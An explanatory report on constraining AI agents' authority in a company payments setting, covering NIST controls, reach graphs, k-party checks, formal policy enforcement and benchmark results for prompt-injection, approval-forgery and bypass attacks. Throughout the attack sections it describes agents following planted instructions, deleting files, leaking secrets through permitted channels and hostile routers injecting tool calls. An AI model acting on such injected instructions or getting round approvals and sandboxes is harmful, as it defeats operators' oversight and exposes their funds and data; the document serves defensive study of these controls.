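A company can look for excess authority before its agent handles any invoices, because much of the evidence is already in its account lists, role assignments and policy files. Standards and official guidance describe what to look for, but the company has to do most of the searching itself.

### What the standards ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*. Three of these controls are directly relevant to privileged components.

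| Control | What it requires | A question for the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Document which duties need different people, and set access rights to match | Can the person who manages access rights also manage the ledger? |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks need | Does the executor need to pay anyone except registered suppliers? |
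| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert someone when any of these happens | Can a service edit the ledger that records its own actions? |

AC-6 and AU-9 also have enhancements for organisations that need more protection. One enhancement to AC-6 is a periodic review that removes privileges nobody needs any longer. Another lets an organisation name software that must not run with more rights than its user, because software with extra rights can indirectly give people access nobody assigned to them. A company cannot apply this rule to its executor or gateway, which need those extra rights, but it can use it to list the services that need the closest examination.

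The enhancements to AU-9 include keeping records on a physically separate system, requiring two people to approve a deletion, and giving some privileged users read-only access. NIST also says only some privileged users should manage logging, since people whose actions are logged could otherwise turn off logging or alter the log.

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Under this advice, agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should be able to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete log entries. Operators should keep a register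 of their agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which seems to rule out paying suppliers.

OWASP, which publishes security advice for software developers, has a guide to threats against agents. The guide recommends checking an agent's access to a tool before each use, limiting how often the agent can call tools, and detecting attempts to get around the limits, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). OWASP's AI verification standard, AISVS, sets out requirements that an assessor can test. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's categories, which include access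 control, memory, agents' actions and human oversight. The paper adds that an assessment can identify a risk of tool misuse, but the running system still has to decide whether to allow each call.

In their summary for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with a companion report on managing agents, Bengio and colleagues recommend setting an agent's permissions for the current task instead of permanently, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond that task. They would have the agent's developer build the checks on tool access, the company that deploys it decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform supply isolated environments for it to run in.

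Very little of this is legally binding on an ordinary company. A law on government information security requires US federal agencies to apply NIST's catalogue, but the catalogue lets each organisation decide many details, such as how often to review privileges. The agencies' joint advice, OWASP's guide and the Singapore Consensus are all recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege for agents as "not yet an enforceable regulation". The European Union's AI Act is law, and its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. That requirement does not apply yet, and it covers records rather than how much access a component has.

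### Permissions granted and permissions used

The simplest way to find excess authority is to compare the permissions a service holds with those it has used. If a service holds 40 permissions and used 8 of them in the past 90 days, its permission gap (the share it did not use) is 32/40, or 80%. The comparison needs a record of use, which has to come from a trial if the system is new. For an existing system, the record can come from its logs before the next change goes live.

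A large gap justifies a closer look, but not deleting all 32 permissions. Some may be for rare tasks or for emergencies, such as cancelling a payment that has just gone to the wrong account. If a service needs a permission about once a year, at random times, there is a 78% chance that it will not use it in a given 90-day period. The service's owner has to say what each unused permission is for. Permissions needed only in emergencies can move to a separate account, or to credentials that the service obtains when it needs them, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for high-impact actions.

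The percentage gives every permission the same weight. Suppose one of the 32 unused permissions lets the service edit the payment policy, and the other 31 let it read harmless status pages. Deleting those 31 leaves the service using 8 of 9 permissions, which cuts the gap from 80% to 11%, but the service can still edit the payment policy.

The result also depends on how finely a system divides its permissions. If it bundles the same 40 permissions into four groups, and the service has used something in two of them, the gap falls to 50%, even though what the service can do hasn't changed. Figures from cloud providers and from companies that sell tools for reducing the gap are therefore hard to compare unless they were counted in the same way.

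A permission can be used and still be much too broad. The joint guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and has write access to most of each machine's files. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent uses its write permission for every update, so the comparison would classify the permission as necessary. Recording which files the agent changes would show that it needs access to only a few folders.

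A review based on use alone can keep a permission that an attacker is misusing. If the attacker has been reading the legal bills through the gateway every week, the logs will show that permission in regular use.

### Who can act through whom

A list of permissions leaves out what a service can get other services to do. Saltzer and Schroeder traced this indirect access for one user and one file, and a reach graph shows it for a whole system. The graph contains the people, services, files and accounts, with an arrow from each one to any other it can control or change.

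Suppose the accounts department has an update service that installs new configuration files. It has permission to write to the configuration folder and to submit requests to the gateway, so that it can report finished updates. It has no permission to propose, approve or release a payment, but the payment policy file is in the configuration folder, so it can change that policy. A program can find everything the service could do by starting with its permissions and repeatedly adding whatever they make possible.

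| Pass | What the update service can now bring about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Writing to the configuration folder; submitting requests | It holds these permissions |
| 1 | Changing the payment policy | The policy file is in the folder |
| 2 | Getting any request approved, without the finance manager | The policy engine follows the file |
| 3 | Paying anyone, up to the limit of the bank credential | The executor carries out approved requests |

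The search stops when a fourth pass adds nothing. Such a search always ends if there are finitely many things to add, because each pass either adds something or is the last. The update service has nearly the same authority over payments as the executor, although the word "payment" appears nowhere in its permissions.

The third pass depends on the power both to change the policy and to submit a request. A search that only checks whether the graph contains a path of arrows will miss that condition, so it would also report a service that could edit the policy but not submit a payment. That report would not be entirely a false alarm, because the service could loosen the policy and the agent could then pay the next forged invoice, but the attack would depend on someone else.

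Once the company has found the path, it can remove it with a small change. It can move the policy file to a folder that the update service cannot write to, or have the policy engine reject any version without the policy author's signature. NIST treats setting access permissions as a security function, and one of its enhancements to AC-6 requires explicit authorisation for anyone who performs such functions. Applying that rule to the update service would have led the company to ask why the service could write to the folder.

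Deciding which arrows to include in the graph is harder. In a scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. No administrator granted the other agents' trust as a permission, so a graph built from access lists would omit it. Such a graph would also omit the route by which the forum agent at Meta led an employee to expose data.

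If the graph includes every possible influence, though, nearly everything connects to everything else. Vendor A connects to the bank, for example, because it can write an invoice that the agent reads, and the agent can propose a payment. Knowing this doesn't help much, because the same is true of every supplier. The graph is more useful if each arrow also records its limits. Suppose the policy engine allows payments only to registered suppliers' accounts, and payments above $1,000 need the finance manager's consent. Without that consent, vendor A can cause only payments of up to $1,000 each to registered suppliers, as often as the rules allow. Neither limit applies to the update service, so the company should deal with it first.

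The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend analysing whole systems for a similar reason. They say security risks often come from interactions between components, and that examining each component alone is not enough. A reach graph also goes out of date whenever somebody adds a tool, moves a file or changes a role, so the company has to recompute it each time.

### Checking how many parties a payment needs

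A program can also check in advance whether a system follows the k-party rule, which forbids any group of fewer than k parties from holding every permission that a task needs. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri showed in 2007 that checking this directly is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once someone names a group that is too small and lists its permissions. To confirm that the rule holds, the checker has to show that no group of fewer than k parties violates it. No known method can do that quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

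Obvious shortcuts can overestimate how many people a task requires. Suppose a task needs six permissions, numbered 1 to 6. Ana holds 1, 2 and 3, Ben holds 4, 5 and 6, and Carla holds 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ana and Ben can do the task together. But a quick method might start with Carla, because she holds the most permissions, then add Ana for permission 1 and Ben for permission 6, for a total of three people. A company that wanted at least three people involved would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

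Mutually exclusive roles make the daily check easier, because a program can find anyone who holds two conflicting roles by going through the users once. Li and colleagues found, however, that checking whether a set of exclusions guarantees k parties is again coNP-complete. A company can therefore confirm in seconds that everyone obeys its exclusions without knowing whether the exclusions are strong enough.

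These results concern the worst case, and payment systems are usually far from it. For example, a company with 200 users and service accounts might want at least three parties involved in paying a new supplier. The checker would have to examine each user alone and each of the 19,900 possible pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. With k = 10, it would have to consider more than a million billion groups of nine.

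Grouping users by the permissions they hold helps even more. Paying a new supplier takes four permissions, and there are only 15 ways to hold at least one of them. Users with the same combination are interchangeable for this check, so the 200 users reduce to at most 15 types and 105 pairs. This limit depends on the number of permissions, not the number of users. A task with 20 permissions could have more than a million types, but few companies would split one payment into 20 separately controlled steps.

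The more likely mistake is to run the k-party check on assigned roles. The update service is assigned none of the four permissions, so that check would ignore it. But the reach graph shows that the service can get any payment request approved and carried out. If it can also register a new supplier's bank details by the same route, it can complete the whole task alone, and k is one. The company should therefore compute reach first and run the k-party check on the results.

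### What automated proof establishes

Policy files can contain hundreds of rules, and people are bad at predicting how so many will interact. Automated policy analysis translates the rules into logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for any request that the rules allow but the company wants to forbid.

Suppose the accounts department has three rules. The first allows payments of up to $1,000 to registered suppliers. The second allows larger payments that the finance manager has confirmed. The third, added later, allows any payment under a signed contract. The company uses the solver to check whether a payment above $1,000 can go through without confirmation. The solver returns an example, such as a $12,000 payment under a signed contract. After the policy author adds the confirmation requirement to the third rule, the solver finds that the rules no longer allow such a payment.

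That answer covers every supplier and amount the formulas can represent. Ordinary tests cover only a selection of requests and could easily miss the contract rule. But the proof applies only to the rules as written, so it cannot establish that $1,000 is a sensible threshold, that the contract records are genuine, or that the executor follows the policy engine's decisions.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, try to connect the rules to what an agent actually does. Their system, FORGE, records the agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a list of facts. One of their rules is:

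`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One FORGE rule blocks an action if the action sends something outside the company, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it carries sensitive information. Other rules pass the labels "Tainted" and "HasSecret" along the graph, from each event to the events that depend on it. If the accounts agent reads vendor A's doctored invoice and then the legal bills, an email to vendor A that depends on both will have both labels, so FORGE will block it.

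Palumbo and colleagues say that people who write such rules can check them before deployment for contradictions and redundancy, and can find the conditions under which a sensitive action would go ahead. They caution that these checks are not always complete for fully recursive policies, in which a rule refers back to itself. FORGE uses recursion to trace influence through any number of steps, so the most useful rules are also among the hardest to analyse in advance. Deciding on a single action is much easier, because FORGE then has a finite list of facts and always reaches an answer.

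FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, as long as two conditions hold. FORGE must intercept every action the policy covers before it takes effect, and the facts it uses must correctly describe what happened. An agent with a built-in tool that FORGE does not monitor would break the first condition, as the agents in Kodathala's test would have.

The second condition can be hard to meet. To test FORGE on airline customer service, Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules that depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling a flight. FORGE has to extract that reason from the conversation. If it extracts the wrong one, it can apply the rules correctly and still refuse a cancellation the airline should have allowed.

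The effect of a missing fact depends on how the author wrote the rule. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so a rule that denies a payment unless there is an approval will block the payment if the approval record is missing, which is the safe result. The rule about outgoing email applies only if there is evidence that the information is sensitive, so if nobody has labelled the legal bills as sensitive, the email may go out. The guarantee holds in both cases because FORGE has enforced the policy as written.

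The guarantee also does not cover a wrong policy. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the user intended, and they state that FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the policy does. Companies usually have their rules in ordinary prose, and FORGE can use a language model to translate them into Datalog. The model may omit a clause or add a condition that is not in the original. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the original text. These checks can catch a missing clause, but not a requirement that the company forgot to write down.

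Finally, Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies that allow actions capable of compromising the trusted components, including changes to the policy or to the state of the running processes. Without this exclusion, an agent could use a permitted file edit to replace the rules while obeying all of them, and FORGE would then enforce the new rules.

The update service could do the same to the accounts department's policy engine. A proof about the payment rules would not reveal this, because the dangerous permission is an ordinary right to write to a folder, not one of those rules. The company would have to check the reach graph for anything outside the enforcer that can change the enforcer's policy, program files or running processes.

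## How well do the limits hold when running systems are attacked?

Testers have to attack a running system to find failures such as an executor that skips a check, or an agent that words a request in a way the rules don't cover. A proof about the policy file can't rule these out. Testers usually report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their forbidden effect, and the false-denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that the system refuses. The two need to be read together, because a system that refused every request would stop every attack but also block all legitimate work.

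### Jing's 313 cases

Jing tested the design that divides each action among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. Jing finalized the benchmark, which has 313 cases in five groups, before testing any version of the system.

| Group | Cases | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | 54 | Whether the agent can still do its work |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Whether the system refuses plain requests to do damage |
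| Bypass attempts | 122 | Whether it recognises dangerous operations in disguise |
| Attacks on approvals | 31 | Whether an agent can alter, forge or reuse an approval |
| Injected faults | 32 | Whether the system refuses to act when part of it is broken |

The main measure, effective attack success, covers 117 bypass attempts. Jing leaves out five others that could never have run on the test machine, so that they aren't counted as attacks the gate stopped. An attack counts as successful if the system permits it, and an "ask" verdict counts as permission. The figures therefore mostly measure permissions rather than damage.

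Jing built eight variants of the system. Five of them faced all 117 attacks and appear in the main results.

| Variant | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 115 | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% |
| Text-matching gate | 51 | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% |
| Full role architecture | 36 | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% |
| The same, plus a check of file contents before execution | 36 | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% |
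| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% |

The sandbox is a set of operating system restrictions on which files a program can change, and it applies regardless of the gate's decision. The other three variants are a historical control, an intermediate bundle of features, and a version that accepts only structured requests. The structured version permitted 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of the 117 could be tried on it, so its rate is not comparable with the others.

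A drop between two rows of the table has a clear cause only if the two variants differ in one respect. The full architecture permitted 15 fewer attacks than the text-matching gate, but it also accepts another kind of request, handles errors differently and keeps fuller records, and any of these changes could explain the drop. The last two steps in the table each add a single mechanism. Checking file contents made no difference to the bypass attempts, but the system then blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3%. Adding the sandbox stopped 27 more bypass attempts. A company that installed the four roles without the sandbox should expect a bypass rate nearer 30.8% than 7.7%.

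The full deployment also refused legitimate work, denying 11 of the 54 normal operations at first count. Jing found that five of these denials were errors in the sandbox simulation, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. The other six were real, for a false-denial rate of 11.1%. The policy gate refused none of the 54. The six failed because the gate's rules allowed work in folders that the sandbox did not, so the operating system blocked tasks the gate had approved. Matching the two lists of allowed folders should remove some of these denials without loosening the gate's rules.

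Because the sandboxed row comes from a simulation, Jing re-ran 94 of the bypass attempts against the real sandbox. Some could not run there, had no effect or gave no clear result, and the agent refused five. Of the 66 that did test the sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6%. This is close to the simulated 7.7% partly by luck, since the simulation gave 3.0% on the same 66 attempts, and none of the five attacks it predicted would succeed took effect in the real sandbox. Three of the real successes deleted files inside the agent's permitted work area, and stray files from the test confounded a fourth. The fifth deleted a file outside that area without being refused, because the sandbox restricted deletion less thoroughly than writing.

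Jing then switched the sandbox off. In 88 valid comparisons, 45 attempts that were refused with the sandbox on went through with it off, and none changed in the other direction. Switching off the sandbox also removed its approval step, so the 45 changes reflect the combined effect of removing both.

### Instructions alone, and the defects that testing found

The models that Jing had only instructed to seek approval did far worse on the bypass attempts. Judged by the majority of five answers per case, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59. They rarely held up legitimate operations, though. Claude Opus 5 held up 1 in 30 and the other two held up none, compared with 6 in 54 for the full deployment.

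The samples differ, so the comparison is only rough. The gap in false denials could be due to chance, but the gap in attacks permitted is much too large for that. Counting a request for confirmation as permission makes the models look worse than they might be in an office. If an attentive finance manager answered those requests, some of the attacks would fail. But the same rule applies to Jing's own system, and a company that runs agents overnight may have nobody to answer the requests.

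The benchmark also exposed four defects that design review had missed: the ledger's lost records, the programming error that caused needless refusals, and two defects that concerned approvals.

- The early gate that checked only the description of an action let an agent change a file after approval. In two of seven such tests, the altered file ran and deleted a decoy that Jing had planted. After the repair, none of the seven ran.
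- A later version accepted some approvals twice. It blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and all of them once the executor recorded each approval as spent.

The reused approvals were hard to detect from overall scores because each reuse looked like an ordinary "allow" in the results. Jing found the approval defects by running the actions to completion and checking what happened to the files.

The tests themselves had problems. Some attacks in the sandbox re-run never reached the agent and could have been miscounted as blocked. In another run, two attacks escaped the test copy and deleted a protected file from the live system. An alarm on that file detected the deletion, and Jing restored it.

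### Blocking an action does not hide the data

Jing measured what agents could do, while Ma and Schmid also measured what agents could reveal. They ran SecureClaw and four alternatives on three public benchmarks with the same model and scoring. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, chat and office work, with an attacker's instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. Its 629 attacked cases test whether the agent follows those instructions. AgentLeak has 496 attacked scenarios and checks whether secrets appear in the agent's final answer, in messages between agents or in their shared memory. Agent Security Bench (ASB) supplied 2,000 cases, 400 for each of five styles of attack.

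Two of the alternatives, IPIGuard and DRIFT, work inside the runtime and try to keep the agent to its plan. Faramesh checks actions at the point of execution but leaves the data with the agent.

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentLeak scenarios with a leak | ASB attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ASB tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
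| None | 31.48% | 93.95% | 91.65% | 70.10% | 0.85% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% | 78.63% | 99.60% | 64.95% | 22.05% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% | 72.18% | 87.75% | 59.79% | 0.45% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 93.95% | 0.00% | 60.82% | 3.70% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 3.23% | 0.00% | 60.82% | 88.90% |

Faramesh stopped every attack in ASB but had no effect on leakage, because the agent had already read the secrets before the executor had an action to refuse. A system that limits an agent's actions therefore also needs separate limits on what the agent can see.

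To find out which part of SecureClaw prevented the leaks, Ma and Schmid removed the parts one at a time and re-ran 24 attack scenarios. Without the reference IDs that stand in for protected data, secrets appeared in messages between agents in five scenarios and in shared memory in two. When they kept the reference IDs but removed the executor's checks, neither kind of leak occurred. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the Faramesh result, which came from a much larger sample.

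Reference IDs don't stop a hostile agent from attempting a payment, so Ma and Schmid attacked the executor's checks separately. They tampered with approvals, callers, sessions and times in 25 ways. The executor refused all 25 attempts and accepted four legitimate requests.

Ma and Schmid used Faramesh's original code but wrote the policies it enforced, so its 22.89% on AgentDojo may reflect those policies as much as Faramesh itself. They credit SecureClaw's high ASB completion rate to the hints it returns after a refusal. In a sample of 50 cases, the hints raised completion from 70% to 86%. Since agents finished 70% of tasks without hints and only 3.70% under Faramesh, something else must explain most of the gap between the two systems.

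DRIFT's results show the risk of relying on one benchmark. It cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 2.38% but stopped very few attacks on ASB, where IPIGuard did slightly worse than no defence.

With no attack under way, the agent with SecureClaw completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while the undefended agent completed 68. Secrets still leaked in 16 scenarios despite SecureClaw. In 15 of them, the secret was in the agent's final answer, which the user is supposed to see.

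All of these figures come from the July 2024 version of one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini. It was small even then, and companies now use much more capable models. Ma and Schmid repeated the ASB test on four other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and again no attack succeeded. Without a defence, 64.6% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, so the model's own resistance does not explain the zero. For leakage, they checked a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, on just 50 cases. It is much less certain how far the 3.23% carries over to current models, because leaks in the final answer depend on what the model writes.

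### How to read a zero

Zero successes in 2,000 attempts does not mean that the chance of success is zero. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 2,000 attempts this is 0.15%. (Ma and Schmid give 0.18%, because their interval allows 2.5% for error at each end.) An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.15% chance of success, would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

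The formula requires independent attempts, but the 2,000 ASB cases are variations on five styles of attack. If a fixed rule treats every case in a style alike, the test amounts to only five attempts, and the upper bound rises to 45%. The correct bound is probably between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the number of cases alone. Adding the runs on the other four models gives 10,000 failures, but it would be wrong to divide the bound by five, because the attacks were the same each time. The repetition is good evidence that changing the model makes little difference, but it provides none about a sixth style of attack.

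Real attackers study a system and try whatever seems most likely to work, rather than drawing attacks at random from a benchmark. *APort Vault* (2026) comes closer to these conditions, since its attacks on payments in a simulated bank came from people competing to win. None of their attacks got past the full authorisation layer. The paper attributes this to a correctly configured policy engine with a well-specified task, and does not extend the result to data theft or other tools.

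A report of no successful attacks also needs to be compared with results from the undefended system. Kodathala tested an authorisation gateway on 20 AgentDojo cases for each of two models and recorded no successful attacks. But no attacks succeeded against the same models without the gateway either, so the result does not show that the gateway helped. No successes in 20 cases is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%. The more useful finding is that the agents attempted seven actions that the attacker wanted, and the gateway blocked all seven.

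In another test, Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios each, although one model completed only four. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, no attack reached its tool on any model. Kodathala points out that this follows directly from the rules, which denied the user the dangerous tools. The test does show that the outcome no longer depended on which model the company had chosen.

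### Faults in the trusted components

In nearly all of these tests, the attacker controls only the agent. Ma and Schmid list what SecureClaw would lose in a takeover, but that list has not been tested. The closest substitute for an attack on a trusted component is a test that deliberately introduces a fault into one.

Muruaga tested the policy's list of forbidden combinations of actions, first complete and then with one combination removed. On 544 data-stealing cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, the complete list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when one combination was missing. That is about 70 times the 95% upper bound on the complete list's failure rate, which is about 0.55% given no successful attacks in 544 cases. Another 510 cases involved direct harm, often through a single permitted action that didn't complete any forbidden combination. In these cases, 60.4% of attacks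 succeeded even with the complete list.

If a policy mistakenly permits a harmful action, the action goes through just as it would if no rule prohibited it. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, reports a test with a deliberately permissive policy in which the harmful action obtained a valid approval and the system carried it out. The approval mechanism itself worked. When the testers sent 32 copies of one request at the same time, only one took effect.

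Failing to protect a sensitive field is the gateway's equivalent of a missing rule. When Ma and Schmid made their gateway miss such fields at random, leaks rose with the share of fields it missed. They also marked up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive, which caused no leaks and left the task completion rate almost unchanged, at about 82%. A company that is unsure whether a field is sensitive should therefore mark it as sensitive.

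*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tests a trusted service that an attacker misdirects. A coding agent works in a sandbox with no network connection, so a service outside the sandbox sends the agent's requests to approved destinations. The agent's legitimate task is to upload a status report to one of these destinations. The attacker's text tells the agent to include a secret in a request to the same destination.

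Singh and Srinivasa compared five arrangements in two sets of runs, the first of 110 and the second of 300. They judged each run by the files left behind and what the receiving server got, without relying on the controls' logs.

- With only the sandbox, they observed no harm. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, because it could not upload anything.
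- With the outside service added, the uploads worked again and secrets went out with them. The service checked where each request was going and ignored what it contained.
- With a further check for known secrets in the contents, every legitimate task succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set still got a secret past the check.

The sending service is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Testing only the sandbox or only counting refusals would have missed the problem.

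Under a stricter rule, the service would send only text that exactly matched an approved report. This stopped both attacks that Singh and Srinivasa tried, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. When they made the rule ignore formatting, it accepted the harmless reports and still rejected the attacks, though they ran this version only four times. All the work used one small model and tasks they wrote themselves. In a separate set of 72 runs, their detector missed three leaks, which they found only by examining the data again.

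An attacker might also influence a policy while the system is writing it. Progent, a system that limits an agent's tool calls, can generate its rules from the user's request. During a long session, software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which may include text from an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tests how the rules change when Progent is given such a summary instead of the request. Keeping the first set of rules for the whole session would prevent an attacker from changing the rules this way, but it also interferes with legitimate work. In sessions with no attack, agents with fixed rules completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got new rules.

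A field survey provides evidence about gateways that are hostile from the start. Many developers reach language models through a router, an outside service that forwards requests to several providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 such routers by Liu and others (not the paper on contract-centred architecture). Nine routers inserted malicious tool calls into the models' replies, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router can do this because it handles everything unencrypted and the agent cannot tell a genuine reply from a substitute.

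In the survey, about 2% of those routers tampered with replies, but that figure does not apply to a gateway a company runs itself. In the accounts department, a hostile router could replace the payee in the payment the model proposes. SecureClaw's executor would treat this like any other request from an untrusted runtime, and its policy would have to catch the wrong payee. No comparable defence covers a hostile gateway between the runtime and the executor, and none of these tests includes such a gateway.

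Some designs are said to survive the failure of a trusted component. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes layered controls for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. If someone misconfigured the gateway, a separate check in the cluster would still refuse a harmful change, and an attack would have to defeat three independent controls. The argument is reasonable, but the paper reports no attack success rates, so it is still an assumption that the three controls are independent.

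### Checks by other teams

Nobody outside the two projects appears to have repeated Jing's benchmark or the SecureClaw tests. Jing, Muruaga and Kodathala each work alone, and all three, like Ma and Schmid, tested systems they had built. Designers may not think to test the attacks they failed to prepare for. Muruaga wrote 24 attack variants that assume full knowledge of the design. The system blocked 23, and the other succeeded through a limitation Muruaga had already documented.

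Peer review provides little assurance so far. Jing has submitted the paper to the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals. Ma and Schmid thank anonymous reviewers but name no journal or conference, and Kodathala's paper is a preprint. However, all four papers come with code or test materials, so other researchers could repeat much of the work.

The closest thing to replication is when competing research teams test each other's systems for comparison with their own. Progent is the best example, because three teams have tested it on AgentDojo.

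| Who tested Progent | Attacks that succeeded | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Its own developers, as cited by Singh and Srinivasa | 1.0% | GPT-4o |
| Muruaga | 0% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with rules written by hand |
| Ma and Schmid | 3.8% | gpt-4o-mini, with an adapter |

All three rates are low, which gives the original claim some support. Findings about useful work have held up less well. CaMeL is a design that keeps untrusted data from influencing the agent's plan. In its developers' tests, the agent solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. When Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL with gpt-4o-mini, it stopped every attack but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The weaker model and the adapter used to connect it may explain much of the fall. Published usefulness figures seem to depend heavily on the model and how the testers connected it, so a company that used them to choose between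 designs could easily choose wrongly.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a university team, tested attacks on 19 models across 40 realistic tasks in which the agent could run any command inside an isolated machine. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed checks did. The choice of judge alone therefore changed the result by about four percentage points, which is more than the gap between some of the defences that these papers compare.

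Nguyen and colleagues also found that stronger instructions to the model cut successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3% in a set of cases where attacks had been especially effective. Instructions worked much better here than in Jing's study, but the two studies used different attacks and wording, and Jing's models judged commands one at a time instead of working through a task. Instructions can evidently reduce the number of attacks that reach the policy engine, though some still succeed.
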